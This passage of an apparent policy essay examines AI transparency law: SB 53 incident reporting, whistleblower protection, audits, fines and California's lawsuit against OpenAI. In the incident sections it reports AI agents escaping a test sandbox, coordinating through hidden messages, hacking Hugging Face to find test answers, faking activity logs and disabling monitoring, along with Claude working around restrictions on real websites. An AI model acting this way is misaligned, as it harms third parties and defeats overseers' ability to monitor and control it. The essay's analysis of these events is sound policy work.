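METR has also worked inside two developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes giving evaluators roughly the same access as an employee who does similar work, usually in the developer's offices. If a result looks odd, they can ask the person who runs the system about it face to face.

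In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped a test environment. Evaluators who work on site still see only what the company lets them see, and at OpenAI they could not question the model involved or directly examine relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

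Charnock and colleagues therefore want the terms settled in advance. A developer would have to give a specific reason whenever it refused a request for information. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information under narrow rules. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if the company failed to deal with them.

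The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators. These promises are voluntary, as Anthropic's commitment to pause was, and neither company has to accept an evaluator who insists on the right to publish.

### Employees as a check

Employees already have the access that auditors must negotiate for, and they know which records to ask about. But they take a much larger personal risk than auditors do if they speak up.

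SB 53 protects whistleblowers in two tiers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Any employee who reasonably believes that a developer has broken the law can report it to the authorities, partly because of an older California statute. Such violations include making false statements about catastrophic risk and failing to follow the published framework. A smaller group, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and report quarterly to the company's leadership.

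The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments in early September 2025 had narrowed the whistleblower clause, which in earlier drafts covered contractors, board members and every employee. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had backed an early draft, said a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk was large enough. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise as a balance between protecting the public and protecting companies from employees who might misuse the clause or reveal trade secrets. The senator behind the bill said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes.

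The newspaper reports that in most cases the law protects employees only after someone has been harmed, which probably makes the law look narrower than it is. The institute reads it as protecting an engineer in any department who reports that the company is ignoring its framework, even before anyone gets hurt. That protection matters most for checking whether a disclosure is true. It also gives developers another reason to write vague frameworks, because an employee can't report the breach of a promise that the company never clearly made.

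Excluding contractors is a more serious gap, since developers often use them to test models. SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators either. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, but the state's own fine is at most $10,000 per violation, and speaking out may cost her money in other ways. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff stood to lose their shares in the company unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it. According to the Public Press, SB 53 does not address the loss of shares.

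Illinois has a similar clause and also lets safety staff use its attorney general's workplace hotline. New York removed its clause from the RAISE Act. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, told MultiState that his office thought state labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

### Should audits be mandatory?

Technology trade groups called the Illinois audit premature because the field has no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. A California Chamber of Commerce representative similarly warned legislators that without clear standards, the auditor registry would lead to audits of questionable quality and create distrust, according to a hearing summary from Citizen Portal. The Business Software Alliance said separate state rules would fragment a field whose national and international standards are still developing.

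TRUSTe's history gives this objection some force, because a poor check can be worse than none if people trust it. The NYU Stern Center replies that Illinois asks auditors only to decide whether a company did what it said it would do, and they can do that without agreeing on how to measure a model's dangers. The center also notes that auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and it expects the requirement to create expertise.

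Requiring audits will certainly create customers for auditors, but demand alone doesn't produce good ones. If developers choose their auditors and no one inspects the auditors' work, the lenient firms may grow fastest. Experience with New York City's hiring-algorithm law suggests that companies can publish many audits without revealing much. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need the government's final approval. Illinois has no such body, though the NYU Stern Center suggests that the state's emergency management agency could at least publish guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

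Outside audits pose a harder security problem for AI than for privacy, because a careless or dishonest auditor could leak a model's weights or the details of a weakness in its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues accept that on-site evaluators will see more secrets than remote ones, sometimes by accident, but point out that a company can control visitors in its own building better than files it has sent elsewhere. It can vet the visitors, supervise them and limit what they take away. Companies already accept comparable risks with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

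Nobody yet knows what a good audit will cost. A fee of $2 million would be 0.4% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The engineers who answer the auditor's questions are the same people who work on safety, and their time may cost more than the fee. Standard contracts and a dedicated liaison would save some of that time.

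The scarcity of experts is the hardest objection to answer, because even with more money, people can't quickly be trained in both auditing and frontier model safety. Many of those who have this expertise already work for the developers, and a cooling-off period strict enough to guarantee their independence would shrink the supply further. But there are only a few large developers to inspect, so a small number of competent teams could cover the industry. A regulator could assign auditors to companies and pay them from a common fee, so that the best teams inspected the most capable models and no developer could replace a team that found problems.

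## Reporting incidents after they happen

An incident report covers a specific event, such as a developer's model hacking another company. Safety frameworks and transparency reports mostly describe plans, tests and judgements, which a company can word loosely. In an incident report, the developer has to describe what happened, and has to file the report within a set time after the event or its discovery. If outsiders learn of the event some other way, they can see that the report was late or missing.

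Privacy law has used this kind of disclosure for more than twenty years, with better results than it got from privacy notices.

### Data-breach notification

In April 2002 hackers got into a payroll database with records on about 265,000 California state employees, who didn't learn of the breach for weeks. The legislature passed the first state breach-notification law that year, and it took effect in July 2003. A business or agency must tell Californians when an intruder obtains certain unencrypted data about them, such as a name and Social Security number. The law originally required notice "without unreasonable delay", and since January 2026 the deadline has generally been 30 days.

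The law soon had effects outside California. In 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. The law didn't require it to notify people in other states, but after a public outcry it notified roughly 110,000 of them too. By 2018 all fifty states had similar laws.

Because states adopted these laws at different times, researchers could compare the change in identity theft in states that had just passed one with the change in states that had not. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti made this comparison in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches accounted for at most about 35% of identity thefts with a known cause,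 so the laws reduced identity theft overall by only about 2%. The true effect could be somewhat larger, because a notice prompts people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed.

In a 2016 survey by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, 26% of American adults recalled receiving a breach notice in the past year. Only 11% of those people stopped dealing with the company, although 62% accepted an offer of free credit monitoring. Many notices apparently go unnoticed. When Peter Mayer and colleagues (2021) showed 413 people which known breaches had exposed their email addresses, the participants had been unaware of 74% of those breaches.

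The laws also affect companies before any notice goes out. Since encrypted data are exempt, a company can avoid sending an embarrassing letter by encrypting its files. Security officers interviewed at Berkeley in 2007 said that the laws had helped them win support for encryption and tighter access controls. But Raviv Murciano-Goroff (2019), who used the age of companies' web-server software as a proxy for investment in security, found only a modest improvement after California's law.

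Breach notification is therefore a modest success. It works without relying on everyone to read the notices, because companies dislike having to send them.

### California's four kinds of incident

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies the same idea to AI, but its threshold for reporting is much higher. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident. The table shows whether this summer's attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, fits each kind.

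| Kind of incident | Harm required | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far less harm |
| A developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no reported injury |
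| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The injury requirements were added to the bill late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says that some categories were narrowed to incidents that "actually result in harm" to address opponents' concerns. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* also attributes the words "death or bodily injury" to the new amendments. Without those words, losing control of a frontier model would be reportable even if no one was hurt.

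The act's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider definition, which includes a theft of weights that damages only property. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not require the developer to report the theft.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in public products, but the agents were supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment. They found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared piece of software, exploited a flaw to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reports that about 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the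 attack.

OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face, the victim, told it about the attack, according to the lawsuit California later brought (Attorney General of California, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). OpenAI then announced the incident on 21 July.

The attack did not come to light through mandatory reporting. At a hearing on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) said that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold and that the recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all been voluntary. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

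Snow's answer is clearly right for the three kinds of incident that require serious harm, but less certain for the fourth. METR, which investigated the attack with Redwood Research, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to get around monitoring. The law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed this evaluation to measure hacking, not deception. The deception would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that nothing close to a billion dollars of damage was likely. A regulator could reply that hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on a real company while hiding their activity from the people responsible for them.

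OES didn't explain at the hearing how it had applied this part of the definition, and METR and Redwood didn't publish their findings until later in August. So despite Snow's answer, it isn't fully settled whether OpenAI legally had to file a report with California.

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. Twenty days after OpenAI announced the attack, its representative told legislators that he could not yet say whether it was a "loss of control" in the legal sense, because the investigation was still under way. If a developer can treat an incident as undiscovered until its lawyers have classified it, the deadline does little to ensure prompt reporting. New York's deadline runs from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for such delay.

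New York's law would not have helped even if it had been in force, because it recognises the same four kinds of incident as California's. The European code covers more incidents. Its signatories, including OpenAI, must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. They must also keep the AI Office informed until the incident is resolved, while California only permits a developer to amend its first report.

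The attack on Hugging Face looks like such a breach. However, the AI Act generally exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. That exemption might cover the unreleased model, but it is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was releasing around the same time. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack to the AI Office.

### How other incidents came to light

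OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search more than 141,000 of its own test logs. It found three cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations with names similar to those of the fictional targets. According to Anthropic's testimony in August, a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator had left the test connected to the internet, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no access. Claude used very basic techniques and did not have to escape from the test environment.

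This is a good argument for publishing incidents instead of only filing them with the state. Anthropic learned what to look for from another company's account and might not have searched those logs otherwise. A confidential report to OES would have had that effect only if the office had passed it on.

In October Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and had usually worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal. Fortune described one case from July, in which the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police filed the tip as spam, but they objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect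 and report the incident.

News of a breach at a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, took even longer to reach the people responsible for the data. An OpenAI agent got into the portal in June. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

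| Incident | When it happened | How it came out | Was a report legally due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July | The victim told OpenAI, which announced it | OES says no under SB 53; not established in the EU |
| Claude enters three organisations' systems | Before late July | Anthropic searched its logs and disclosed it | OES treats the disclosure as voluntary |
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal | June | The government heard in September | Not established |
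| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | Reuters reported it in September | Not under SB 53, according to Mission Local; otherwise not established |
| Claude acts on government and other websites | Various; the false police tip was in July | Anthropic disclosed it in October | Not established |

None of the reported facts in the Medicare and police cases clearly meets SB 53's definition. Nobody is known to have been injured, and Claude Haiku may not be a frontier model under the law. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. At the August hearing, Anthropic's representative said that a non-frontier model had also been involved in one of the earlier break-ins, and suggested that legislators reconsider the computing-power threshold.

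The Medicare case also shows why ordinary breach laws do not fill the gap. They generally require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, since a criminal hacker is unlikely to do so, but an organisation cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. When the intruder is an AI agent, the company behind it has records of what it did, so that company may know more about the breach than the victim does.

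SB 53's incident-reporting provisions don't require a developer to tell an organisation attacked by its model, even when the incident qualifies for reporting. Breach notification laws require companies to tell the people affected, and legislators could add the same duty to AI incident reporting without settling how dangerous an incident was. A hospital needs to know that an AI agent has copied its records, whether or not the incident suggests a catastrophe is coming.

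A deadline also doesn't make companies detect incidents faster. OpenAI learned about the attack from Hugging Face, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip. If the deadline is counted from when a company discovers an incident, a company that rarely checks its logs will face few deadlines. A reporting law would therefore work better alongside a duty to monitor agents and to search old logs when another developer reports a new kind of failure.

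### Reports received in California

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the state's portal had received any reports. He answered that OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents, but gave no number. The office's page for submitting reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, has no figures either. The first yearly summary is not due until 2027.

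If OES's summary counted zero incidents, the public could not tell whether nothing reportable had happened or developers had failed to report it, as with the missing hiring-algorithm audits in New York City. OES could make the summary more useful by also stating, without naming companies, how many incidents it learned of from the press or victims and why it decided that each did or did not qualify.

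Members of the public can use the portal too, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. But the form must include a field for why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident. A victim may not know that an AI model was responsible, let alone whether the model deceived its developer.

Bauer-Kahan thought the state would probably learn more from the companies' voluntary accounts than from SB 53. She may be right about this summer, but a company decides how much to volunteer. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A law could require a company to answer those questions whether or not it wanted to.

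### Where to set the threshold

A high reporting threshold excludes near misses, which are often the most useful incidents to learn from. Snow told legislators that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour in its agents in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If the law had required OpenAI to report this, OES could have asked what it was doing to contain the agents before they reached another company. It is far from certain that this would have prevented the attack, since OES would have needed staff who understood the warning. But under the present definition, companies have to report such behaviour only if it meets the narrow test for deception.

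A low threshold produces too many reports. Agents take billions of actions, and a duty to report every unauthorised one would fill the portal with reports of failed logins and misread instructions. Privacy regulators have had a mild version of this problem. After the GDPR introduced a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches, Britain's data protection regulator received about 500 calls a week on its breach line. In roughly a third of the calls, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach did not need reporting.

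The number of serious AI incidents looks manageable so far. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Suppose five developers each reported 80 such incidents a year, and an analyst spent two days on each:

5 developers × 80 incidents × 2 days = 800 working days, or about four full-time analysts

These inputs are guesses, and the number of incidents could grow quickly as companies run more agents. But an office with four competent analysts is a small expense for a state, and finding people who can recognise the one alarming report among 400 is probably harder than paying them.

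A low reporting threshold can work if the system protects the people who report, as it does in aviation. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976, and now receives more than 100,000 a year. It removes the names, and a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. People therefore have a reason to report mistakes that nobody else saw. An AI developer has less reason to volunteer a near miss, because its report could help the attorney general build a case against it.

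A state could set different thresholds for different reports. It could require a full report within days when a model enters an outside system without permission, and a short monthly list of cases where agents escaped a test environment or tampered with their logs but did not reach any outside system. The first rule would have covered the incidents involving Hugging Face, Medicare and the three organisations that Claude entered, without requiring anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The monthly list would help analysts notice if one kind of failure was becoming more common.

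California may move in this direction. Singer and colleagues see how to sort incident information as one of the main choices the state still has to make, and they want it to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. After the attack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November a state report recommended expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Until the legislature acts, a developer whose agents break into another company's servers without injuring anyone will usually have no clear duty under SB 53 to tell the state.

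## Enforcing published promises

A developer with no duty to report an incident may still have broken a public promise. If it said its test environments were secure and its agents then escaped from one, an attorney general can compare the claim with what happened. American privacy notices got most of their legal force from comparisons like this.

### How privacy policies became enforceable

The FTC brought its privacy cases under the US ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It also presumes that express claims are material, so it can enforce a privacy policy that hardly anyone has read.

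The FTC first used this power to enforce an online privacy promise against GeoCities, which hosted free personal web pages. GeoCities had told new members that it would not share optional details from its sign-up form, such as their income and education, without their permission. The FTC alleged that marketers got the details anyway. GeoCities settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid no fine. The final order, in February 1999, required it to post a clear privacy notice.

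The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. It can put the company under an order, often for 20 years, and seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2012, Google paid $22.5 million, less than 0.1% of its yearly revenue, for breaking such an order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, yet its share price rose the day news of the settlement came out.

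Law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that these cases had become the most important body of privacy law in the United States. Almost every company settled, so courts rarely ruled on the cases. But lawyers who advised companies studied the FTC's complaints and settlements much as they would court decisions, and warned their clients accordingly.

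Solove and Hartzog also thought the FTC had begun holding companies to more than the exact wording of their policies. In 2009, for example, it brought a case against Sears, which had paid customers $10 to install software that tracked nearly everything they did online, including their banking. Sears had disclosed this deep in a long licence agreement, but the FTC treated the disclosure as inadequate because customers would not expect such tracking from the short description they saw first.

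### The advantage of promising less

Suppose two online shops sell their customers' addresses. One had promised never to do so, while the other's policy said it "may share information with selected partners". The first shop has deceived its customers, and the second has probably told the truth. Customers of both have lost the same privacy, but a lawyer would advise the first shop to copy the second's policy.

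The ban on unfair practices limits this advantage because it applies even to a company that promised nothing. But unfairness is much harder to prove than a broken promise, because the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits do not outweigh it.

Long before it regulated AI, California passed the Online Privacy Protection Act. Since 2004, the law has required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy covering certain topics, and has made it unlawful to break that policy knowingly or through material negligence. Websites could no longer avoid liability by saying nothing, but they could still choose what to promise. Over the following years, they wrote the longer policies full of "may collect" that Amos and Wagner documented.

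SB 53 has the same basic design, because a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework but chooses most of its content. Suppose one developer promises in its framework not to release a model until two outside teams have each tested it for 30 days, while another promises to seek outside views "where appropriate". If both release a model after a week of internal testing, the first has broken the law, but the second probably has not. At its next yearly review, the first developer could adopt the second's wording and publish a justification.

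SB 53 goes further than the privacy law in some ways. It requires developers to explain how they make decisions, such as how they determine when a model is too dangerous to release, and an attorney general could argue that an empty answer does not describe an approach. Scrutiny from specialists and European regulators also makes an empty framework less attractive. But a vague framework still has a legal advantage.

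### What a maximum fine costs

California's maximum of $1 million per violation is the same for every large developer, while the EU's maximum usually rises with turnover. The table shows both maximums for a company just above California's $500 million revenue threshold and for one with $20 billion in revenue.

| | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California: maximum for one violation | $1 million | $1 million |
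| Share of yearly revenue | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| Time the company needs to take in that much | 17.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| EU: 3% of turnover | $15 million* | $600 million |
| Time the company needs to take in that much | 11 days | 11 days |

*The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million is slightly higher if a euro is worth more than a dollar.

A company that is thinking of breaking a rule will also consider whether anyone would find out. Roughly:

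Expected fine = chance of being caught and fined × size of the fine

Suppose that skipping a required test lets a company release a model a week early, which raises that week's revenue by 1%, and that the chance of a maximum fine is 10%.

| | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue from skipping the test | $96,000 | $3.85 million |
| Expected fine in California | $100,000 | $100,000 |
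| Expected fine in the EU | $1.5 million | $60 million |

On these assumptions, California's penalty is just large enough to deter the smaller company. The larger company would gain more than the fine even if it were certain to pay the full $1 million. In Europe, a chance above about 0.6% of receiving the maximum fine would deter the larger company. The 1% and the 10% are guesses, and extra revenue is not all profit, but the larger company's result in California would hold even if either number changed a lot.

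No one knows how likely violations of SB 53 are to be detected. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Journalists cannot look for violations in the confidential reports that developers send to the state. At an August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

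The attorney general's office plans to improve its chances of enforcing the law by hiring an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. When a watchdog accused OpenAI in February of breaking SB 53, the office would neither confirm nor deny to Fortune that it was investigating. That is normal for a law enforcement agency, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has followed up on a complaint.

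The calculation leaves out several costs that could matter more than a single fine:

- **Repeated violations.** If a court treated each day of neglect as a separate violation, 39 days would bring the larger company's expected fine up to its gain.
- **Court orders.** An order that delayed the larger company's next model by four weeks would cost it about $15 million on the same assumptions, 15 times the maximum fine.
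- **Reputation.** Business customers may leave, and staff may resign. But a fine for breaking a technical commitment may get little attention, and Facebook's investors were evidently not alarmed by $5 billion.

It also leaves out the harm to everyone else. If skipping the test raised the chance of a billion-dollar disaster by one percentage point, expected damage would rise by $10 million, more than the $3.85 million the company gained. A company that cared only about fines and revenue would still skip the test.

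### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, four months after its agents hacked Hugging Face. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and up to 100 others can be added.

Bonta's case rests on two older laws that apply to businesses generally. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, a condition that harms or endangers a whole community. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and an order to stop the practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face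 hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices.

The unfair-competition claim depends partly on what OpenAI told the public. The Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI gave three kinds of misleading assurance:

| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, for weeks, that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources |
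| It monitored its models robustly | It learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later |
| Its test environments were secure enough to stop models from breaking out | It kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them |

The state's claim against OpenAI closely resembles the FTC's case against GeoCities, except that it concerns an assurance about safety rather than a promise about data. The state has to show that what OpenAI told people was untrue. OpenAI could argue that general words such as "robust" are opinions, or that its controls were strict by the standards of the time. A promise that included a number would leave less to dispute.

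The nuisance claim does not depend on a broken promise. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta argues uncontrolled agents endanger the public, and that the complaint mentions power grids, hospitals, emergency infrastructure and financial institutions. If a court accepts this argument, a developer could not protect itself by publishing a vaguer framework. California's courts have been fairly open to such claims. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing its dangers. But Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021, partly because it thought the state was stretching nuisance law to cover problems that legislators should handle. An AI developer could make the same objection.

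Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. His office subpoenaed the company at the end of September. Although OpenAI had admitted to more than 80 losses of control, it allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, it supplied only a little public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, OpenAI answered the subpoena largely with material it had already published.

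OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesperson said the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further cases. He added that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on either side's account.

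Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that the complaint cites the company's disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Using such admissions is fair, since publishing them should not protect a company from liability. But other developers' lawyers may now advise them to publish only what the law requires. Courts and attorneys general could reduce that risk by favoring smaller penalties for companies that disclose problems promptly.

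### Where SB 53 fits in

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but neither the caption nor the introduction mentions the AI law, SB 53. An SB 53 violation could still be part of a broader claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice.

Still, California's first major lawsuit over a frontier developer losing control of its models is not framed as an SB 53 case. One reason may be that the state's emergency office did not consider the attack a reportable incident.

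That explains why California might not sue OpenAI for failing to report the attack, but the duty to follow a published framework applies even if nobody gets hurt. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies included commitments in its published framework, he has described something very close to an SB 53 violation. If they did not, or if the commitments were too vague to break, the older laws were the safer choice. Those laws also cover misleading statements about any subject, while SB 53's ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework.

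The older laws may even cost OpenAI more than SB 53. One maximum penalty under SB 53 equals 400 violations at $2,500 each, but California courts have sometimes counted violations broadly. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, but the company had circulated a very large number of misleading documents. A judge who counted a violation for every document containing a misleading safety promise, or every customer who received one, could reach a large total here too.

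Other states are also relying on general consumer law. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. It sued under a deceptive-practices act that allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and also alleged fraud, negligence and nuisance. PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims in all. At least eight states had sued the company over its chatbot before California did. These lawsuits suggest that published safety claims can have legal consequences even without a transparency law. Such a law adds most when it forces a company to make a specific claim that it would otherwise avoid.

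### The European Commission's plans

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month over their agents' break-ins. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

These would be important early tests of the AI Act's powers over general-purpose models. The Act's safety duties apply whatever a developer has published, so the Commission does not need to find a misleading promise. It can also fine a company, up to the same 3% maximum, for refusing a request for information or giving a misleading answer. Such a fine would be a quicker remedy than a court fight for the kind of obstruction Bonta alleges.

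The companies' best defence may be the Act's research exemption, which some lawyers think covers these incidents. If they are right, the maximum fine will not matter. A formal investigation is only a first step, and regulators seldom impose the maximum. But for a company with $20 billion in revenue, even a tenth of the maximum would be $60 million.

### The free-speech limit on disclosure laws

American legislators cannot fix vague promises simply by dictating what developers must publish, because the First Amendment protects companies from some kinds of compelled speech. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state can usually require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much more suspicious of laws that make a company express an opinion.

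California has already had to give up one set of disclosure requirements. A 2022 law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X Corp., the owner of the social network X, sued. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that these reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made a company take a position on controversial questions in terms the state had chosen. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

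A second decision from the same court, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), involved a requirement closer to AI risk reports. A children's privacy law required online businesses to assess whether their products could expose children to harmful content, and to give the assessments to the state on request. The court blocked that requirement too, objecting that it made businesses give opinions about harmful content and act as the state's censors.

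Developers could use both decisions against SB 53, which requires them to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. They could argue that the danger of advanced AI is controversial, and that a company should not have to discuss it in the state's terms. The state could persuasively reply that SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not which opinions people may read, and that it lets each developer describe its own approach. That freedom makes the law easier to defend in court, but it also lets developers write vague frameworks.

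xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over AB 2013, California's law on training data, in December 2025, days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compels speech, is too vague to follow, and takes its trade secrets without compensation by making it describe its datasets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, but did not make a final decision on whether it is constitutional.

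If xAI won on trade secrets, the ruling would threaten SB 53 less directly, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets. It could still push legislators toward confidential reports, which outsiders could not check. A broad ruling on compelled speech would be more serious, because it could apply to reports to a regulator as well as to public documents.

Legislators can lower the constitutional risk by making their questions more factual. For example, "How many days did outside evaluators spend testing this model?" has a definite answer that expresses no opinion about AI. An attorney general could also use the evaluators' records to prove an answer false.

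## Whether disclosure leads to stronger rules or replaces them

If a developer truthfully reports that outside evaluators spent three days testing a model, the state laws don't require any longer testing. Somebody still has to decide how much testing is enough, but critics of notice and consent think disclosure laws make legislators less likely to do so, because they can claim to have already dealt with the problem.

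The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards have long made this case about privacy. In *Privacy's Constitutional Moment and the Limits of Data Protection* (2020), they argued that laws built on the fair information practice principles treat mass data collection as normal, as long as companies follow the right procedures. They feared that Congress would pass a weaker version of Europe's law and consider the matter settled. On this view, privacy notices did more harm by replacing rules on what companies may do than by going unread.

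Hartzog applied the argument to AI in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. He called transparency a "half measure", along with audits and ethical principles. He thought these were worth having, but expected companies to turn them into box-ticking unless lawmakers also restricted how companies design and use AI.

### Privacy law after 2000

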